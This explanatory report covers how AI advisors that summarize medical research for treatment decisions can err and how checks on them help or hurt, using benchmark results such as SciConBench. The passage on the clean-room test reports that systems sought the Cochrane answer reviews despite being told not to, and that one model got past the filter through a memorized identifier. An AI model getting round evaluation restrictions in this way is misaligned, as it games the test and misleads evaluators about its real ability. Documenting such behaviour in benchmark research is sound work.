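# Checking AI Advisors That Summarize Research for High-Stakes Personal Decisions

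## What an evidence advisor does and when a check on it helps

An evidence advisor is an AI system that finds research, combines it into a conclusion and offers that conclusion as guidance for a particular decision. Doctors ask these systems about treatments at work, and patients use them before, after or instead of an appointment. Unlike a conventional search engine, which returns documents and leaves the reader to draw a conclusion from them, an evidence advisor also draws the conclusion, and the user sees little besides that conclusion.

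In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung describes relatives in South Korea who asked ChatGPT about their back pain when they could easily have seen a doctor. The stakes can be higher. In a hypothetical case, a woman with a slipped disc and pain down one leg asks an evidence advisor whether to have the operation a surgeon has offered or to rely on medication and time.

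### From the question to the decision

The system first has to turn her question into one that research can answer. Medical researchers usually specify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO for short). Here the population might be adults with a slipped disc and leg pain, the intervention surgery, the comparison medication, and the outcome pain after one year. The choice of outcome can change the answer. If surgery works faster but medication catches up, surgery will look better at six weeks but not at two years, and she may not notice which outcome the system picked.

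The advisor then searches the literature. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes test agents that could search the web, open pages and search open-access papers. Each search returned ten results unless the agent requested more, and a smaller model summarized every web page before the agent read it. Commercial products may work differently, but any system of this kind reads a sample of the literature, some of it only in summary.

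The advisor then selects studies, dropping those that look unreliable or do not fit the question, and synthesizes the rest by weighing conflicting results to reach one conclusion. It might conclude, for example, that surgery relieves leg pain sooner but makes little difference later. The advisor also states how confident it is, either in words such as "probably" or with a formal grade. A confident error is a wrong or unsupported statement made with no sign of doubt.

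A recommendation goes further than a conclusion because it applies an average result to one woman, with her own age, job, other illnesses and fear of hospitals. Finally, she decides, alone or with the surgeon.

An error at any stage passes into the later ones. If the search missed the best trial, careful synthesis will not recover it. The later stages also tend to hide the earlier ones, because she sees a recommendation and some references but no list of the studies that the system left out. According to iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), an October 2026 editorial in JAMA, the American medical journal, warned that a citation does not guarantee that the source was read correctly or that it is relevant to the patient.

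### The human standard: systematic reviews and GRADE

Researchers summarized evidence long before AI systems did, and their method is the usual standard of comparison. A systematic review is a study that finds, appraises and combines all eligible research on one question, using a method fixed in advance. Fixing the method in advance stops reviewers from choosing studies once they know which answer each one favors. The best-known collection is the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. According to Jung and colleagues, a Cochrane review may cover from a few publications to hundreds, and ends in a conclusion about a paragraph long. A review often takes experts months.

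Reviewers also grade how far a reader can trust each estimate. In the GRADE system, this certainty of evidence is high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the grade if the trials have serious flaws, if their results disagree, if the patients differ from those in the question, if the estimate is imprecise, or if unfavorable studies seem to have gone unpublished. A low grade means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, not that the treatment fails. For the woman with the slipped disc, "surgery helps, high certainty" and "surgery helps, very low certainty" are different advice, so a summary that omits the certainty leaves out information she needs.

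AI products have begun to adopt this vocabulary. In *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, Pennic (2026) reports a feature that uses the GRADE framework to rate medical literature as the system answers. GRADE itself rates the whole body of evidence behind an estimate, so a user should check whether a label applies to that whole body or only to a single source. Neither kind of label shows whether the AI system has misread sound evidence.

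### Products in use in late 2026

OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers medical questions from the literature, has the best-documented use of any clinician tool. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study of its use in JAMA in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the study found that 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Three of the study's researchers work for the company. The study measured use but not whether the answers were right.

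Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* classifies 51.9% of clinicians' questions as clinical decision-making, mainly treatment and management, and only 13.9% as diagnosis. Many questions fell outside the clinician's own specialty. Nonalgorithmic reports that this share ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Access is also getting easier. Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that on December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence offered all US hospitals free integration with their electronic health records.

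Its main rival, UpToDate Expert AI, answers from material that some 7,600 experts have already selected, appraised and graded, rather than searching for evidence when a question arrives, according to 鲁网's *威科UpToDate Expert AI亮相第20届中国医院院长年会* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese news site. People therefore do much of the searching and selecting, and the AI system has to find the right passage and apply it. The publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2026), says that about 2,500 US hospitals and health systems have chosen the product, but this figure does not show how many clinicians use it or how often.

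A large minority of the public takes health questions to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason. Some 22% use them for information about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of the health users called the information not too helpful or not at all helpful, but that measures satisfaction and is weak evidence of accuracy. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. Since July 2026, people in the US have also been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

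Deep-research agents, such as OpenAI Deep Research, run many searches and return a long report with references. The Pew and KFF figures do not separate them from ordinary chatbots. AI search summaries, such as Google AI Overview, appear above search results whether or not the person wanted an advisor. In an earlier KFF poll, 68% of adults had sought health advice from search engines in the past year. That is a rough upper limit on how many saw AI summaries when seeking health advice, since an unknown share of those searches produced one.

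### Who can check the advice

Four parties could catch a mistake: the person who asked, a professional such as the surgeon, another AI model, and an outside auditor or regulator.

The woman with the slipped disc knows her own circumstances better than anyone, so she can notice that the advice assumes a desk job when she lifts boxes for a living, but she is unlikely to notice a missing trial. Her surgeon can examine her and knows the operation, though professionals have less of an advantage on questions outside their own field, which make up a large share of what clinicians ask OpenEvidence. In a Wolters Kluwer survey that 鲁网 cites, 77% of doctors said they would compare an AI answer with the original source or a trusted database. Automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself) makes them less likely to follow through.

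A second model can repeat the search in minutes at little cost, but it may miss what the first one missed. Some doctors already combine tools this way. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion.

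Auditors and regulators almost never act in time to protect a particular patient from a bad answer, but they can improve later answers or get a bad product withdrawn. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight monitors many outputs in order to redesign or retrain the system, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts.

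Gaube and colleagues also set a demanding standard for human oversight. The overseer must be deliberately assigned and trained, understand enough to see when something is wrong, and have enough control to act on it. A surgeon might meet that standard, but a patient reading a chatbot's answer at home has the control and usually lacks the assignment, training, and understanding. Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight can itself introduce errors, which discussions of "a human in the loop" often omit.

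### When a check helps

That warning has a simple arithmetic behind it. A checker can do two useful things, reject wrong advice and let correct advice through, and can fail at either. Four rates describe the situation:

- *e*, the advisor's error rate: the share of its advice that is wrong;
- *d*, the detection rate: the share of wrong advice that the checker rejects;
- *f*, the false rejection rate: the share of correct advice that the checker rejects;
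- *b*, the error rate of whatever the person does after rejecting the advice.

"Wrong" here means that the advice favors an option which sound evidence and the patient's own priorities would not favor. A decision can then end badly by three routes. The advice is wrong and the checker accepts it, which happens at rate *e*(1 − *d*). The advice is wrong, the checker rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too, at rate *e·d·b*. Or the advice is right, the checker rejects it anyway, and the fallback is wrong, at rate (1 − *e*)·*f·b*. Adding these gives

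final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + *e·d·b* + (1 − *e*)·*f·b*

Suppose the advisor is wrong 5% of the time, the checker rejects 30% of the wrong advice and 10% of the correct advice, and the fallback is wrong 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, the advisor gets 50 wrong. The checker rejects 15 of those and misses 35. The fallback corrects 9 of the 15 and leaves 6 wrong. The checker also rejects 95 of the 950 correct answers, and the fallback gets 38 of those wrong. The total is 35 + 6 + 38 = 79 wrong decisions, an error rate of 7.9%, compared with 5% without the check. This check makes decisions worse, even though the checker is three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one.

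For a check to help, the mistakes it repairs must outnumber those it creates: *e·d*(1 − *b*) must exceed (1 − *e*)·*f·b*. Rearranged, this becomes

*d*/*f* > [*b*/(1 − *b*)] ÷ [*e*/(1 − *e*)]

The right-hand side is the odds that the fallback is wrong divided by the odds that the advisor is wrong, which is 12.7 in the example. A checker who catches 30% of wrong advice would therefore have to reject fewer than 2.4% of correct answers. If the false rejection rate stays at 10%, no detection rate is high enough, and even a checker who caught every error would leave a final error rate of 0.058.

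The threshold moves a great deal with the other two rates:

| Advisor's error rate (*e*) | Fallback's error rate (*b*) | *d*/*f* must exceed | Largest useful *f* when *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 66 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 12.7 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.19 |

The fallback deserves as much attention as the checker. If the woman distrusts the advice, *b* may be low if she goes to a second surgeon and high if she does what worked for a neighbor. In the example, cutting *b* from 0.4 to 0.1 with the same checker lowers the final error rate to 0.046, slightly better than with no check.

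The table also shows that a check is less likely to help when the advisor is more accurate. The checker in the example does harm when the advisor errs 5% of the time but helps when it errs 30% of the time. Whether to second-guess an advisor therefore depends on its error rate, which is poorly known for treatment decisions. As iamedicale points out, most published evaluations concern diagnosis and exam-style questions, while doctors mostly ask about treatment. Jung reports that about half of OpenEvidence's conclusions contained at least one claim that contradicted the matching Cochrane review. That figure is not the error rate *e*, because an answer can get one fact wrong and still favor the right option.

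The ideal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0). Becoming more skeptical of all advice does not bring a checker closer to this ideal, because it usually raises both rates, just as becoming more trusting usually lowers both. The ratio rises only when the checker gets better at telling good advice from bad.

All the input rates here are illustrative. The formula assumes that rejection leads to one fallback, equally reliable whether the rejected advice was right or wrong. In practice, the cases the advisor gets wrong may be hard for everyone. If the fallback fails 60% of the time in those cases and 20% of the time in the others, the final error rate in the example is 0.063, which is still worse than no check. The formula also omits other options: a user who doubts the advice might keep looking, ask the advisor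 for its sources, or wait.

The formula also treats every mistake as equally bad. The woman cannot undo an operation, but she can usually stop a medication and have the operation later. In the example, the check creates about four mistakes for each one it repairs, so it would be worth having only if the mistakes it repairs were more than about four times as harmful as those it creates. That could well be true if the check were used only on advice to operate.

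## How errors enter between the papers and the conclusion

An evidence advisor can miss a study, rely on one it should have excluded, misread a result, or claim more than the results support. Much of the evidence on these failures comes from SciConBench, a benchmark that Jung and colleagues built from Cochrane reviews. They gave AI systems questions expert reviewers had already answered, then compared the systems' conclusions with the reviewers'.

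They also read 20 randomly chosen logs, which record a system's searches, the pages it opened and a summary of its reasoning. In 18 of the logs, the system drew a wrong or unsupported conclusion from what it had found. In six, it failed to find or choose the right sources, so at least four logs contained both kinds of failure. Twenty logs are too few to give precise rates, but a better search engine would probably not fix most of these failures.

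### Missed and poorly chosen studies

When retrieval failed in the logs, some systems opened older studies and passed over newer, better ones, while others used studies that didn't fit the question. An advisor would make the second mistake if it answered the woman with the slipped disc using trials of people who had back pain but no leg pain. Jung and colleagues add that even the stronger systems missed some of the relevant evidence, so six in 20 is probably an undercount of omissions.

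The amount a system reads may explain part of this. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best system in the main evaluation, made about 15 tool calls per question when it could not reach the Cochrane review, about eight of them to open web pages. Eight pages may be enough for a question with four trials, but not for one with fifty. DR Tulu, a small research agent, had the lowest score and almost never opened a page. About 93% of its calls went to a search that returns short passages from papers. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of similar size, opened pages far more often and did much better. But DR Tulu also had trouble following instructions, so its reliance on short passages may not fully explain its low score.

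A checker can find a missing study only by comparing the advisor's references with an independent list. The obvious choice is the list of studies included in a recent systematic review.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers whose findings are unreliable because of error or misconduct. They announce retractions, so a system could avoid most of these papers by checking a database. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to an extract on the blog beSpacific, Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. Some of the companies have since tried to fix the problem.

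Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They took 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited, and asked each tool five questions about each one. The first two questions asked for an overview of the paper's topic and a list of relevant articles, the third asked for a summary of the paper, and the last two asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. In answering the first two questions, Microsoft Copilot included a retracted paper without flagging it for two of the 15 topics, and SciSpace, a research tool, did so for eight. ChatGPT 5 did best across the five questions, answering all of them correctly for eight papers. Three research tools did not do this for any paper. OpenEvidence, which the researchers analyzed separately because it covers only health care,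 did well on topic overviews, but they report in their preprint that it answered all five questions correctly for only 2 of 13 papers.

The five-question score is stricter than a patient needs. The researchers marked "controversial" wrong when the correct answer was "retracted", but an advisor can protect its user by leaving out a retracted paper, even if it can't explain what was wrong with it. The overview figure is more relevant to advice, although a tool that finds few papers of any kind will also look safe by that measure.

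*AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test of chatbots on 93 questions drawn from retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying the particular paper behind a question. A system that gets better at finding papers will also find more retracted ones, unless something filters them out.

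Models are unreliable at recalling whether a paper has been retracted, so their memory is a poor substitute for looking it up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three offline models about 161 high-profile retracted articles, and the models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. The models almost never made the opposite mistake, producing only 28 false claims of retraction when given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. A model's claim that a paper was retracted is therefore worth following up, but the absence of such a claim means very little. Asking for a quality assessment does not help either. In an earlier study described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217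 retracted or publicly questioned articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or the concerns.

All of these tests deliberately started from retracted or questioned papers. They show what happens when such a paper is relevant to a question, but not how often this is the case for an ordinary patient's question.

### Real citations and misread results

AI systems have a history of inventing references, but OpenEvidence seems largely to have overcome this. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 standardized prompts and analyzed all 4,979 citations returned. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but they did not test whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic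 review of 11 studies, also found no invented citations, but it did find errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate. Few users will find such errors by opening every source, because each answer has about 33 citations. This is one reason for the interest in automated citation checking.

MedEvidence, an earlier benchmark, tests how well models read studies without also testing whether they can find them. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had used, as full text where it was freely available and otherwise as abstracts. Each question asked how a treatment affected one outcome, and the model chose from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The best model, DeepSeek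 V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time.

Newer models have long since replaced these, so the score is mainly of historical interest. It also needs a human comparison, which Polzak, Lozano and colleagues added in the version they presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Clinicians working under time limits did better than every model but still scored below 75%, so some of the models' shortfall reflects how hard it is to reproduce a reviewer's judgement quickly.

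A model can misread studies even when it has them in front of it. One model was asked whether more patients survive to leave the hospital when an untrained bystander giving CPR presses on the chest continuously, without pausing for rescue breaths. It answered that there was no difference, because the three trials had found similar survival rates, with no significant difference. The reviewers pooled the same trials and found survival 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). A single trial can be too small to show a real effect, which is why reviewers combine the data instead of counting how many trials reached significance. The model's answer would pass a citation check, since all three trials exist and none found a significant difference.

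Other errors are figures that appear in none of the documents the system retrieved. Jung and colleagues found precise effect sizes and risk reductions of this kind in the SciConBench logs. These errors are easier to catch because a reader can search the cited paper for the number.

### Reversed effects

Jung and colleagues also examined 30 AI conclusions by hand to see why they differed from the reviews. They were most concerned about conclusions that changed the direction of an effect, for example by presenting a beneficial treatment as useless or harmful.

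One example concerns surgery for a spontaneous bleed in the upper part of the brain. o3-deep-research reported that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery when patients had early open surgery rather than medical management alone. The Cochrane reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may raise the chance of a good recovery and reduce deaths.

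Both statements could be right, because the system described early open surgery while the reviewers considered clot-removal surgery more generally. A finding of no significant improvement also doesn't rule out a real improvement. Still, a family deciding about surgery might refuse it after reading the system's statement but consider it after reading the reviewers'.

### Overstated certainty

AI systems tend not to conclude that the answer is unknown, even when that is the right conclusion. In MedEvidence, the models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Their accuracy also fell as the certainty of the evidence fell. Polzak and colleagues describe this as a lack of scientific skepticism. The models tended to accept striking results from small or badly run studies, which a skeptical reader would discount.

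One question was whether starting HIV drugs early rather than later raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in patients who also have a fungal infection. One study found no significant difference and another found a significantly higher risk. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases, the estimates were imprecise, and the people diagnosing the reaction, which is partly a matter of judgement, knew which treatment each patient had received. A model given both studies answered that the risk was higher. The researchers also tried prompting models to summarize each study's design and population and grade its evidence, but the problem persisted.

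The researchers' second piece of evidence for missing skepticism is weaker. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's answer and only 41% of the time when none did. However, the researchers determined whether a study agreed by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. The model had therefore already failed the questions with no agreement using each study separately, so its low score on them partly reflects their difficulty. The poor results on "uncertain effect" questions do not depend on this step.

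The same problem recurs in SciConBench, where the models were newer and were told to state explicitly when evidence is limited, low quality or inconsistent. In the logs, systems claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "insufficient" or "very uncertain", even after retrieving the Cochrane review that called it uncertain. Jung and colleagues also found the opposite error, where a system described evidence of high or moderate certainty as weak. This could lead a patient to turn down a treatment known to work.

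The DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, shows how an uncertain finding can become firm advice. Cochrane reviewers asked whether the diet prevents cardiovascular disease. They judged the evidence on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and of low to very low certainty, mainly because the trials were small, short and at high risk of bias. Gemini 3 Pro, which could have found this review on the open web, called the diet a "powerful intervention". It cited "high-quality evidence" that the diet reduced both cardiovascular risk factors and cardiovascular disease more than usual eating habits did.

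The error probably entered where the answer combined the diet's effects on risk factors and on disease. A trial that lasts a few months can measure blood pressure, but too few participants will have a heart attack in that time to show whether the diet prevents them. The system may have taken good evidence about risk factors and applied it to disease as well.

Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks an evidence advisor whether to start the tablets his doctor has proposed or change his diet first. An advisor relying on the reviewers' conclusion could tell him only that nobody yet knows whether this diet prevents heart attacks or strokes, so he should not count on it to replace treatment. An advisor relying on Gemini's conclusion could firmly recommend trying the diet first, as a proven way to prevent them. He would find no fault in the reasoning, because the recommendation follows from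 Gemini's conclusion. To catch the error, he would have to ask which outcome the high-quality evidence was about and how long the trials had lasted.

### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A conclusion can also go wrong by covering more outcomes, or more kinds of people, than the studies did. Jung and colleagues found that systems often merged separate results into one general verdict. The systems emphasized a few prominent outcomes, such as deaths or pain, and left out others that matter to patients, such as quality of life.

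One question was about programs that combine several kinds of behavior change for children under ten with obesity. Perplexity's model Sonar-reasoning-pro generated the conclusion that these programs "consistently improve" physical activity, eating habits and knowledge about obesity. The reviewers had assessed outcomes separately and much more cautiously. They wrote, for example, that the programs may slightly improve health-related quality of life. A parent choosing a program would expect considerably more from the model's description than from the reviewers'.

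Some errors start with the choice of studies, since a system that includes trials from outside the question tends to reach too broad a conclusion. In other cases the system has the right studies but drops their qualifications. If the woman with the slipped disc reads that surgery is effective for slipped discs, she does not learn that the finding may apply only to leg pain, only in the first months, and only to people whose symptoms had already lasted for some time. Each of those limits could change her decision, and she can look for them by comparing the people and outcomes in the cited abstracts with those in the advice.

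Jung and colleagues give examples of overgeneralization but no separate rate, so it is unclear how common it is compared with the other errors.

### How SciConBench scores a conclusion

SciConBench had 9,214 questions as of October 2026, and its makers add new Cochrane reviews every month. A language model rewrites each review's stated objectives as a question in the PICO format, and the review authors' conclusions serve as the reference answer. Medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92% of them faithful to their reviews.

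The main evaluation tested eight AI systems on 268 reviews, all published after January 2025 so that none of the systems could have seen them in training. A system with web access could still find the published review and copy its conclusion, and systems tried this even when told not to use Cochrane reviews. Jung and colleagues therefore ran a clean-room test, in which the system can search for studies but cannot reach the expert review that contains the answer. Their software removed search results that came from Cochrane's websites, had "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, or were published after the review. It also blocked web pages that contained "Cochrane" or the review's title.

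A check of 150 search results and pages found that the filtering software had removed every copy of the reviews, but some indirect leaks remained, such as news coverage. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the filter by using an identifier it had memorized to request a review from Europe PMC, a public archive of research papers. The researchers then blocked that route.

To score an answer, a language model splits it into atomic facts, which are statements that each contain one piece of information. Another model, acting as judge, labels each fact as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or not supported, which includes facts the review does not address. Let *n* be the number of facts in the answer, *S* the number supported and *C* the number contradicted. Then

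precision = (*S*/*n*) × (1 − *C*/*n*)

Recall measures coverage. If the reference conclusion contains *m* facts and the answer includes *k* of them,

recall = *k*/*m*

The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a system cannot score well by making one safe statement or by listing everything it can find.

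For example, suppose an answer contains 30 facts, of which 15 are supported, 2 contradicted and 13 not supported. Its precision is 0.5 × (1 − 2/30), or 0.47. If it includes 4 of the 10 reference facts, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.43. Every system's average F1 in the main clean-room evaluation was lower than that.

### What the systems scored

The table gives the average F1 for selected systems on the 268 reviews. "From memory" means the system had no search tools, and "open web" means it could reach the Cochrane review.

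| System | From memory | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| OpenEvidence | – | 0.522 | – |
| Google AI Overview | – | 0.384 | – |
| Google AI Mode | – | 0.361 | – |

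Every system that took the clean-room test scored lower on it than on the open web. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse in the clean room than when they answered from memory, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about the same in both. Much of the benefit of searching seems to come from finding a conclusion that experts have already written.

If a good, recent review answers a patient's question, the open-web score is the relevant one. If her question is new or unusual, her advisor has to work from individual studies, and the clean-room score is a better guide.

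In the September 2026 update, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a clean-room F1 of 0.411, higher than the 0.337 from the main evaluation. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the update used 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026. The six other models in the update scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

Almost all systems did worse on reviews of treatments than on other reviews, such as those about prognosis. Treatment reviews made up 89% of the sample and most closely match the questions in this field, such as whether to have an operation or take a drug.

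The three deployed products could all access the Cochrane reviews, yet at least one fact contradicted the review in 50.8% of OpenEvidence's conclusions, 56.3% of Google AI Overview's and 59.0% of Google AI Mode's. OpenEvidence also left out nearly half of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. The prompt asked each product to discuss uncertainty and contradictions in the evidence, so a user who types only a question may get a less careful answer.

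### How far to trust the scores

The scores depend on judgements that experts find difficult. When two doctors labeled the same facts for precision, they agreed on 69% (Cohen's kappa 0.519). Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and researchers usually call a value near 0.5 moderate. For recall, the doctors agreed on 83% of facts (kappa 0.658). The AI judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.512 for precision and 0.695 for recall. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a doctor, but its labels are no more certain than a doctor's.

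The judge can also be too literal. In one case, a system wrote that antibiotics do little to shorten acute rhinosinusitis in children. The review reported no benefit for the common cold or for persistent purulent rhinitis. Both doctors thought the conditions were close enough to count the claim as supported, but the judge marked it unsupported.

A larger problem is that a true statement, such as a side effect from a drug label or a result from a newer trial, lowers an advisor's precision score if the review does not contain it. Of the facts in OpenEvidence's answers, 59.8% were supported, 3.0% were contradicted and 37.2% were not supported. Its precision of 0.58 would be a fair measure of its accuracy if all the unsupported facts were false, but the same formula would give 0.94 if they were all true. The real figure is somewhere between, and SciConBench cannot show where. Recall does not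 have this problem, so the finding that OpenEvidence omitted nearly half of the reviewers' points is more reliable.

The 50.8% figure also sounds worse than the 3.0% per-fact rate behind it. OpenEvidence's answers contained about 28 facts each. If each fact had an independent 3% chance of contradicting the review, about 57% of answers that long would contain at least one contradiction. Longer answers therefore look worse on this measure even when they are no less accurate. In the clean-room test, GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts per answer, and 81% of its answers contained a contradiction. DR Tulu wrote about 16 facts per answer, and 45% of its answers contained one, even though each of its facts was slightly more likely to contradict the review (5.3%, against 4.5% for GPT-5.1).

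Because contradictions are rare, a small error rate in the judge would also matter. If the judge wrongly labeled one in every hundred other facts as contradicted, about a third of OpenEvidence's apparent contradictions would be false alarms. The judge could also have missed some real ones. The doctors' reference set contained only 19 contradicted facts, too few to establish how often the judge makes either mistake. Their guidelines also counted overstatement and overgeneralization as contradiction, so the label covers much more than reversed effects.

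To estimate what an expert would score, Jung and colleagues also submitted the reviewers' own conclusions from 100 of the reviews as if an AI system had written them. These scored 0.95, which shows that the scoring process loses little when an answer closely matches the reference. But a second team of experts, working independently and choosing their own words and emphasis, might score well below 0.95. Nobody has measured this, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.411 and 0.95 comes from errors by the AI system.

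F1 is also a poor measure of how dangerous errors are. In the example with 30 facts, replacing the two contradicted facts with harmless unsupported ones would raise the score only from 0.43 to 0.44, even if one of the contradicted facts was that a helpful operation does not work. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They call the harm that errors do to people's decisions "decision loss", note that it may differ between patients, and leave it to future research.

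## From average results to one person: lessons from personalized evidence services

An advisor can summarize the research correctly and still give someone bad advice. Trials measure what happens to groups, but the woman with the slipped disc wants to know what will happen to her. Her risk may differ from the trial participants', she may have left out an important fact, or she may care about different outcomes. SciConBench would not detect these problems because it involves no patient.

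### Relative and absolute risk

The relative risk reduction is the proportion of a risk that a treatment removes. The absolute risk reduction is the difference between the risk without treatment and the risk with it. If *p* is a person's baseline risk (the risk without treatment) and *r* is the relative risk reduction, then

absolute risk reduction = *p* × *r*

Suppose a drug lowers the ten-year risk of stroke by 25% and causes a serious bleed in 1 of every 100 people who take it. Two people ask about it, one with a 20% baseline risk of stroke and the other with a 2% risk.

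| Per 100 people over ten years | Baseline risk 20% | Baseline risk 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes without the drug | 20 | 2 |
| Strokes with the drug | 15 | 1.5 |
| Strokes prevented | 5 | 0.5 |
| Serious bleeds caused | 1 | 1 |
| Net serious events prevented | 4 | −0.5 |

The drug prevents five strokes for each bleed it causes in the person at higher risk, but causes two bleeds for each stroke it prevents in the person at lower risk. "This drug cuts strokes by a quarter" is true for both. If a stroke and a bleed are equally bad, the benefit exceeds the harm only above a baseline stroke risk of 4%, so only the person at higher risk should take the drug.

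A person's values can reverse that conclusion. Someone at 2% risk who considers a stroke three times as bad as a bleed would weigh a benefit of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 against a harm of 1, and could reasonably take the drug.

A user can check for this problem by asking the advisor how many people out of 100 with the same risk would have a stroke with and without the drug, over what period, and how many would have a bleed. If the advisor answers without asking about age, blood pressure or past strokes, it is using someone else's baseline risk. That baseline will often be too high, since trials tend to recruit people at raised risk to see enough strokes in a few years.

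The calculation assumes that the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in everyone, which is often but not always a fair approximation. The risk of harm also varies. Older people tend to bleed more, for instance, so a high risk of stroke may come with a high risk of bleeding.

### When the research does not fit the person

Trial participants may differ from the patient in more than baseline risk. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*, Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024) note that people with complex illnesses often don't qualify for trials. They write that in some specialties good evidence supports less than 20% of daily decisions. In their conclusion, they state more broadly that nearly 80% of care decisions lack high-quality evidence. They cite the same 2010 paper from a congenital heart disease journal for both claims, so the figure could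 be quite different in other fields.

Standard treatment also changes after a trial ends. The Hospitalist's *On Second Thought* notes that many studies in a Cochrane review of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, predate the routine use of early revascularization (promptly reopening blocked arteries). An advisor could summarize that review accurately and still mislead a patient who recently had this procedure.

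Users may also leave out facts that the advisor needs, as lay users did in an Oxford trial. A doctor about to prescribe will usually ask about pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines, but someone typing a question at home may not think to mention that she is trying to conceive. The advice could then be dangerous for her, even if it fits what she typed.

Two people with all the facts can reasonably choose differently. If surgery relieves leg pain sooner but makes little difference after two years, a woman who will lose her job unless she is lifting boxes again next month has a good reason to have the surgery. Someone who can work from a sofa may prefer to wait. The advisor can't settle this from the literature, so it has to ask about the person's circumstances or explain how the choice depends on them.

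### MetaMed: literature research for individual clients

Several services tried to apply research to individual people before chatbots could. MetaMed, a New York company that operated from 2012 to 2015, used human researchers.

Pogorelc describes MetaMed's process in *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*. A client first spoke to a case manager. The company collected the client's medical records and worked out with the client which questions to research. Its team then searched the literature, looked for funding and publication bias, and wrote a ten-page report for the client and a doctor to read together. This took about two weeks. MetaMed sometimes suggested a blood or genetic test that would help the analysis, which was a good way to get missing facts.

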